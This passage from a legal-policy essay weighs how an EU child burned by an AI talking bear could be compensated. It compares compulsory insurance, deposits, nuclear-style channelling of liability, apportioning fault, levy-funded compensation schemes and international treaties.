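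Compulsory insurance can still be too narrow to cover a victim's injury. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which made breast implants from unapproved industrial silicone, had the insurance French law required, but the policy covered only harm that occurred in France. After the company collapsed, a German patient claimed against the insurer. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not prevent the insurer from relying on that limit. A law on toys would have to require cover for injuries in every EU country where the toy is sold. It would also have to deal with exclusions for generative AI, which American insurers have been able to add to standard business policies since January 2026. Otherwise a toymaker's policy could cover physical defects in a talking bear but not harm caused by what the bear says.

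Tran notes that large insurers are testing policies for losses caused by chatbots' false answers. Insurers do best when they can identify the victim and measure the harm, as they generally can when a child is burned. But if no insurer will cover a talking bear at a price a small toymaker can pay, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that strict liability would impede the use of AI agents if companies had no practical way to insure against it. One answer is that parents can learn something important about a toy from an insurer's refusal to cover it.

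A deposit avoids arguments about the wording of an insurance policy, but it is usually too small for serious injuries and expensive for small sellers. Suppose a seller sells 5,000 bears a year at €40 each, for €200,000 in revenue. If the marketplace holds back 5%, it has €10,000, which is less than one €15,000 award. A fixed deposit of €50,000 would cover three such awards but only 2.5% of the €2 million for a child who needs lifelong care. It would also tie up a quarter of the seller's annual revenue.

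### Directing every claim to one company

After a nuclear accident, victims claim against the plant's operator, even if a supplier caused the accident, and don't have to prove fault. Lawyers call this channelling. Tran traces the approach to the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because companies were reluctant to build reactors while insurers could not cover the possible damage. Under the Paris Convention, the treaty for much of western Europe, cover comes in three layers: at least €700 million in private insurance, €500 million from the national scheme and €300 million from the member states together.

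The bear's hardware maker is the closest equivalent to the operator. Directing every claim to it would be very bad for the family, because the maker is in Shenzhen and the German retailer would no longer be liable in variants A and B. Tran warns that many AI companies are too small to carry all the liability, and calls choosing the right company "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible".

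The model developer is larger and easier to reach. It could spread the cost over millions of users, ask customers what they are building, and require toymakers to show proof of insurance before opening an account. But it would pay for misuse it could not see. If the hardware maker removed the developer's filter and never mentioned that the user was four, the developer would owe the compensation and then have to try to recover it from the hardware maker in China. The developer of an open-weight model would not even have an account to close. Some developers would exclude toys or the EU from their terms, and toymakers might switch to a model from a company with no assets in Europe, which would recreate the original problem.

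Experience with nuclear accidents is mixed. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese law directed claims to the operator, TEPCO, so victims knew whom to ask. The law had required TEPCO to hold financial cover of ¥120 billion, but compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. TEPCO could pay only with enormous government support. A Tokyo court rejected claims against the companies that supplied the reactors, including General Electric, because only the operator was liable. According to Tran, when states drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that channelling liability to the operator put too much on it and let negligent companies escape.

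A law on toys could borrow the guaranteed defendant without the immunity for everyone else. The importer or marketplace would always have to pay the child and would have to carry insurance, but could then recover from the hardware maker or the model developer. EU law already comes close to this in variants A and B, but it doesn't require insurance.

### Splitting liability by contribution

Making each company pay only for what it did may seem fairer. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the making of an AI product into layers, from choosing what the model optimises for to supervising the finished product. At each layer, a court would ask what the company intended, whether its decisions foreseeably contributed to the harm, and what share of the responsibility it should take. For the bear, the model developer would answer for the model's general tendencies and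 known failures, while the hardware maker would answer for the instruction, the filter and the decision to sell to small children.

Suppose a court gives the hardware maker 80% of the responsibility and the model developer 20%, and the family can collect only from the developer:

| Rule | Family collects from a €15,000 award | Family collects from a €2 million award |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | €3,000 | €400,000 |
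| Each company is liable for the full amount | €15,000 | €2,000,000 |

So a strict split leaves the child with most of the loss. Hilbert would avoid this by making each company liable for all of the harm when several companies' choices caused it and nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. The burn looks like such a case, since the model produced the dangerous answer and the hardware maker's filter let it through. But if the model was sound, its developer owes the family nothing under either rule.

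The usual objection to full liability is that it can be very hard on a company with a small share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer one 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. That is harsh, but if each defendant owed only its own share, the victim might collect only $1,000.

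Their experiment points to another danger in dividing fault. They asked 199 American participants to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, and 36% put some of the blame on the AI system itself. When told that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked to divide the blame again, participants often moved some of it to the victim or the person using the system. They did so in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. None of the scenarios involved a toy, and a German judge may reason differently from an online volunteer. Still, a court that divides fault for the burn might assign some of it to the parent who switched the bear on.

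Nguyen and colleagues suggest keeping companies and users fully liable when they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Colorado's 2026 law, by contrast, divides liability between AI developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination claims. The EU directive leaves that division to a later claim between the companies, which is a better place to address Hilbert's questions.

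### Compensation funds and Article 8(5)

A fund could pay the child without anyone first having to find a company that can. Article 8(5) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) lets member states use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, "preferably not funded by public revenues". Germany's new Product Liability Act does not appear to create such a scheme.

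Article 8(5) leaves a gap in variant C. It covers victims only when nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, but the hardware maker in Shenzhen is liable, solvent and still in business, and simply doesn't pay. A German fund that followed the wording strictly would reject the family's claim. Germany could probably write a broader rule, since the directive harmonises companies' liability and a fund would leave that liability unchanged, but no court has considered this.

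The money could come from a levy on AI toys. If Germans bought 200,000 a year and the levy was 50 cents per toy, the fund would receive €100,000 a year, enough for six awards of €15,000. A single €2 million award would use up the levy on 4 million toys. A fund this narrow would need insurance or a low limit on each award.

A broader levy would raise far more. BEUC says 15 million parcels arrive in the EU every day. One cent on each would raise about €55 million a year, enough for roughly 3,650 awards of €15,000, although the fund would then have to cover injuries from all kinds of products. The EU has already agreed to charge a handling fee on direct imports, with collection due to start by 1 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform*. That fee is meant to cover customs costs, so a levy for victims would need its own legal basis. The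 same payers could be charged both.

Careful sellers would object, with some justification, that they were paying for careless ones. A fund also gives the hardware maker no reason to improve the bear unless the levy reflects the risk or the fund recovers what it pays out. The fund could take over the child's claim and sue in China. It would face the same obstacles as the family, but with hundreds of claims it would have a much stronger reason to pay for a test case on enforcing German judgments there.

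Two American vaccine funds show how the standard of proof affects who gets paid. One has been financed since the 1980s by a tax on each dose. Hilbert reports that about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A separate programme for Covid vaccines requires stronger evidence, and by mid-2025 it had paid fewer than 50 of about 14,000 claims. A fund for AI toys would need some check against false claims, because a burned child might own a talking bear that had nothing to do with the injury. But the fund would pay almost nobody if it required a transcript from a server in Shenzhen.

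### Tran's comparison and the prospects for a global scheme

Tran compares four fields in which states have tried to share losses across borders:

| Field | How it works | Why it may not suit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | International no-fault programmes paid for injuries from Covid vaccines, including in countries with weak courts | Vaccination clearly benefits the public; a state-backed AI fund could leave companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses |
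| Nuclear power | The operator is strictly liable, with layers of private and public cover | AI companies are often smaller, and it is harder to decide which one should pay |
| Finance | The International Monetary Fund coordinates help in a crisis | Most AI accidents are not urgent enough to force states to cooperate |
| Environment | States negotiate over slow, widely shared damage | They disagree about who is responsible and put short-term interests first |

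Tran does not propose a particular global scheme and expects rivalry to limit any that emerges. The United States and China each want to keep their advantage in AI and distrust what the other discloses. A state in that position may prefer to let foreigners suffer some of the harm from its industry rather than burden its own companies. The participation of these two states would matter most for a bear with a Californian model and a Shenzhen manufacturer.

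Nuclear law shows that rivals can still make treaties, but that doing so can take a long time. States agreed the Paris Convention in 1960 and the Vienna Convention in 1963, and nothing linked the two until 1988. By then Chernobyl had spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention and paid foreign victims nothing.

Compensating a burned child doesn't require a treaty on that scale. Tran's own classification lists harm with an identifiable victim and a measurable loss as the kind that ordinary insurance handles best. The EU could require insurance for every talking toy sold to its residents without US or Chinese agreement. It could also refuse entry to uninsured toys, but customs officers would have to find them among the 15 million parcels.
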